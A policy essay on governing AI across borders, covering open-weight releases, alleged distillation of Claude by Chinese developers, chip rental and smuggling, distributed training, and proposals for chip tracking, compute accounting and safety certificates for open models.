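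Open weights therefore damage incident reporting the most. They also make regional membership less useful, because even if every member withheld its dangerous models, the region would still be exposed to those that outsiders release. NDTV Profit reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month of 2026.

Hosted models are easier to govern because they can be switched off, but this also gives foreign customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. In *How the US and China Can Step Back*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that after the June shutdown, Washington will struggle to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models, since American ones might suddenly become unavailable.

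### Distillation across borders

A company can acquire some of a rival model's abilities without obtaining its weights through distillation, in which one model learns from the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

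The later figures, in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), are much larger:

| Company | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the later account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
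| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

These numbers measure how much the companies used Claude, not how much their models improved. Anthropic says that some of the traffic consisted of customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded to Claude, and that Moonshot passed off the answers as its own model's work.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. But the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

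China has rejected the accusations twice. In July, its Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models followed American ones, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The short interval proves little either way, since a company that distils can also release models soon after its rivals. In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

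The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its example differs from what Anthropic alleges. American companies can openly download Chinese open-weight models, whereas Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of using fake accounts to reach a service closed to them. The ministry came closest to answering this when it complained that American companies impose unfair geographic restrictions on their users, as reported in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*.

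Distillation mainly weakens export conditions. A state that withholds chips hopes to delay a rival, and distillation shortens the delay. Anthropic argues that distilling on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls still matter. That is true for a company with hardly any chips, but one with a moderate supply can use distillation to get further than the controls were meant to allow. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, so the first developer's safety promises do not carry over to the second.

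Developers can defend their models against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. But Anthropic expects a lasting contest in which each side adapts to the other, and it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences were looser, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). That report relies on anonymous sources, but distillers would be expected to turn to a less protected model. If a coalition tried to keep its models from outsiders, as O'Keefe proposed, its security would therefore depend on its least careful member.

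### Renting chips in another country

For several years Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them abroad. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing time is not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

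Renting computing power abroad weakens both export conditions and site inspection. Even if China admitted inspectors to every data centre on its territory, they would learn nothing about a model that a Chinese company had trained on rented chips in Malaysia.

The United States changed its position in November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round its restrictions. Under its new rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers at this scale have 90 days to get a licence.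 The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Serious work is still possible within that limit. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, 750 chips would need about five months to complete the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over rented computing, which suggests that it doubted it already had that power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. A data centre that challenged the rule in court could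 quote the bureau's earlier advice.

Customers can also move faster than regulators. A week before the rule took effect, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described companies trying to secure capacity before Washington acted. The Trump administration has alleged that Moonshot used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and the company reportedly also sought access in Europe, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Nvidia now refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

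The bureau decides each licence individually, so it could ask Chinese customers for safety tests or incident reports in return for access. So far, its published conditions cover who owns the customer but not the safety of the models the customer trains.

### Smuggled chips and scattered training runs

Smuggling lets buyers evade export conditions, and it prevents site inspection because inspectors do not know which building to visit. Indirect evidence of smuggling is hard to interpret. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after American controls began, but billing addresses do not show where the chips went. The November rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the US government sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there.

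When Chinese companies could rent chips with little legal risk, they had less reason to smuggle them. Washington may have made smuggling more attractive by restricting rentals.

Training spread over several sites creates a different problem for inspectors. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a great deal of data, so developers usually put them close together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect better methods to make it possible to train one model across many data centres. Several sites with about 5,000 chips each could then share a large training run, and an inspector at any one site might see nothing above the agreed limit. Scher and Thiergart think a state that wanted to cheat would choose this method, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

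The American rule addresses this by adding together "linked data centers" that share computing or workloads, but someone has to discover the link. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections instead. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text answers but too slow for the updates chips exchange during training. Inspectors could then check the cables without seeing any of the company's code.

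### Companies and staff that move

A company may also be able to escape a territorial rule by moving its headquarters. The November rule applies to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing developer counts as Chinese. If the founders moved the parent company and its headquarters to Singapore, the company might fall outside the rule, even with the same engineers and the same model. A move can also bring a company under a country's rules, and American officials have pressed G42 to become an American company.

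Relocation weakens incident reporting most, because a company's duty to report to its home government may end when it leaves. A regional agreement has the same weakness if it covers only companies based in the region. Staff moves are even harder to track, because when a few experienced researchers take jobs abroad, they take know-how that customs checks can't detect.

### One attack across four states

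Suppose a company in state A rents 5,000 chips in state B, trains a model there and posts the weights online. A criminal in state C downloads the model and uses it to shut down hospitals in state D.

| State | What it could have done | Could the company or criminal have gone elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| A, the developer's home | Required tests and stopped the release | Only by moving the company |
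| B, where the chips are | Identified the customer and asked what it was training | Yes, to any state with spare chips |
| C, where the criminal is | Arrested the criminal | Yes, the download works anywhere |
| D, where the hospitals are | Protected its networks and reported the attack | Yes, the criminal could pick another victim |

A's participation would have mattered most, because A had authority over the company while the model was still on the company's own servers. B could have helped only if it had asked about the model's safety. Conditions like G42's would not have been enough. B's refusal would have achieved little unless most other states with large data centres had refused too.

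Even if C and D had belonged to the same region and inspected each other's laboratories perfectly, the attack would still have happened. Their participation matters afterwards, when D sees the damage and C can seize the criminal's computer and identify the model. A can then warn other users or stop the company from releasing a stronger version. If C does not share what it finds, D may never know which model the criminal used, and A may not learn that its company's model caused harm.

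NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report that a Chinese-speaking hacker recently used AI agents to attack as many as 100 organisations. The agents ran on DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude. Anthropic could close an account that used Claude. If the hacker ran downloaded copies of the other models, neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, which makes Kimi, could have seen or stopped the attack.

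### What remains tied to a place

Large-scale training still needs data centres and advanced chips. A state can find a big data centre, meter its electricity and send inspectors inside. Few factories make advanced chips, and they cannot easily move, which makes the supply easier to control, although that may not last. Amir notes that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei that the controls were meant to block.

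Companies have owners, bank accounts and offices, and they need customers. A developer that sells in the EU therefore cannot escape the AI Act by incorporating elsewhere.

Governments are already collecting some of the information a verification system would need. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Under the American rule, suppliers that ship chips without a licence to American-owned companies in the five countries must file monthly reports listing the buyers, destination, product, quantity and computing power. Together, these records could be the start of a chip register.

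### Checking the chips and what they compute

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Manufacturers would report each chip, inspectors would count the chips on delivery, and cameras would confirm that they stayed in place. Inspectors could start immediately if states let them in. The tracking would show where the declared chips are, but not what they are being used for.

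Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to check what the chips are doing. The operator declares every job, and inspectors re-run samples on computers that both sides trust. They then work out whether the time left unexplained is enough for a forbidden job. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, takes about 690,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of the month, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, too few for the forbidden run. After two months, the total is 720,000, which is enough. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a running total across months, and also across sites, because training can be scattered.

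Other proposals put the check in or beside the chip. A chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers in known places. It would need a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes pairing each AI chip with a secure processor that can report what the chip has done or block forbidden uses. States that distrust each other could design it together, or pass everything through two processors, one made by each side, that lock the device if their outputs differ.

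An international body would oversee production and keep a register of factories, chips and data centres. It would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and test them thoroughly. If a manufacturer has tampered with *n* devices and inspectors sample a share *p*, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance of catching any one tampered device, is 0.001, inspectors have about a 63% chance of catching at least one in a batch of 1,000, but only about 10% in a batch of 100. Sampling would therefore help to prevent a large secret training run, which needs many chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model, so sampling would do little to stop a leak.

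Baker and colleagues divide the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against states |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with declared jobs | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
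| Power meters and other sensors | Measured use has to match the declared total | Unsolved technical problems, and trusted computers needed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on each other's programmes | In use for other weapons, hard for third parties to check |

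The methods that reveal most about a chip's work are the least proven. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart forecast that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A first agreement would therefore have to depend mainly on inspectors, cameras and staff willing to talk, as nuclear inspection did.

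None of this controls a model that people have already downloaded. Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they think the system could govern the most powerful models. They are probably right about training, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. The system would therefore protect against an open model only if it led someone to test the model before release.

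### Safety certificates for open models

MacCarthy, a technology-policy scholar at Georgetown University, proposes checking AI models where people download them. A neutral standards body would set tests for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test and certify all AI models. Before hosting a foreign open model, American cloud providers and platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to confirm that it had passed. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

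The proposal is attractive mainly because it needs no promise from the developer or its government, since Washington can regulate the platforms directly. It would also give developers that want to keep American customers some commercial reason to submit their models. Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, according to an analyst MacCarthy cites, and Airbnb and DoorDash are among the American companies that use Chinese models. The Montreal Protocol similarly made an exception for non-parties that complied.

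But a platform can only refuse to host a file, and the file may be available elsewhere. If an auditor had failed GLM-5.3, American businesses would have obeyed the rule, but Z.ai could still have posted the model on a Chinese site, where the criminals the rule was meant to stop could have downloaded it. The certificate would therefore control access to a market far better than it controlled the spread of a dangerous model.

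Auditors should also test the model as people can actually run it, without filters that run only on the developer's servers, such as DeepSeek's, and assume that some users will try to remove any safeguards built into the weights. Users also publish many altered versions of popular models, so a platform would need to decide which changes require a new test. Limiting the requirement to the most capable models and their close relatives would keep the work manageable.

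Politics may be a harder obstacle. China's commerce ministry says nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and it already describes American restrictions as an attempt to suppress competition. If auditors failed only Chinese models, or took months longer to test them, that complaint would be convincing. MacCarthy's plan reduces this risk by applying the same tests to American models. The plan would work better if the EU and other large markets accepted the same certificate, because developers would then have more to lose by posting an untested model.
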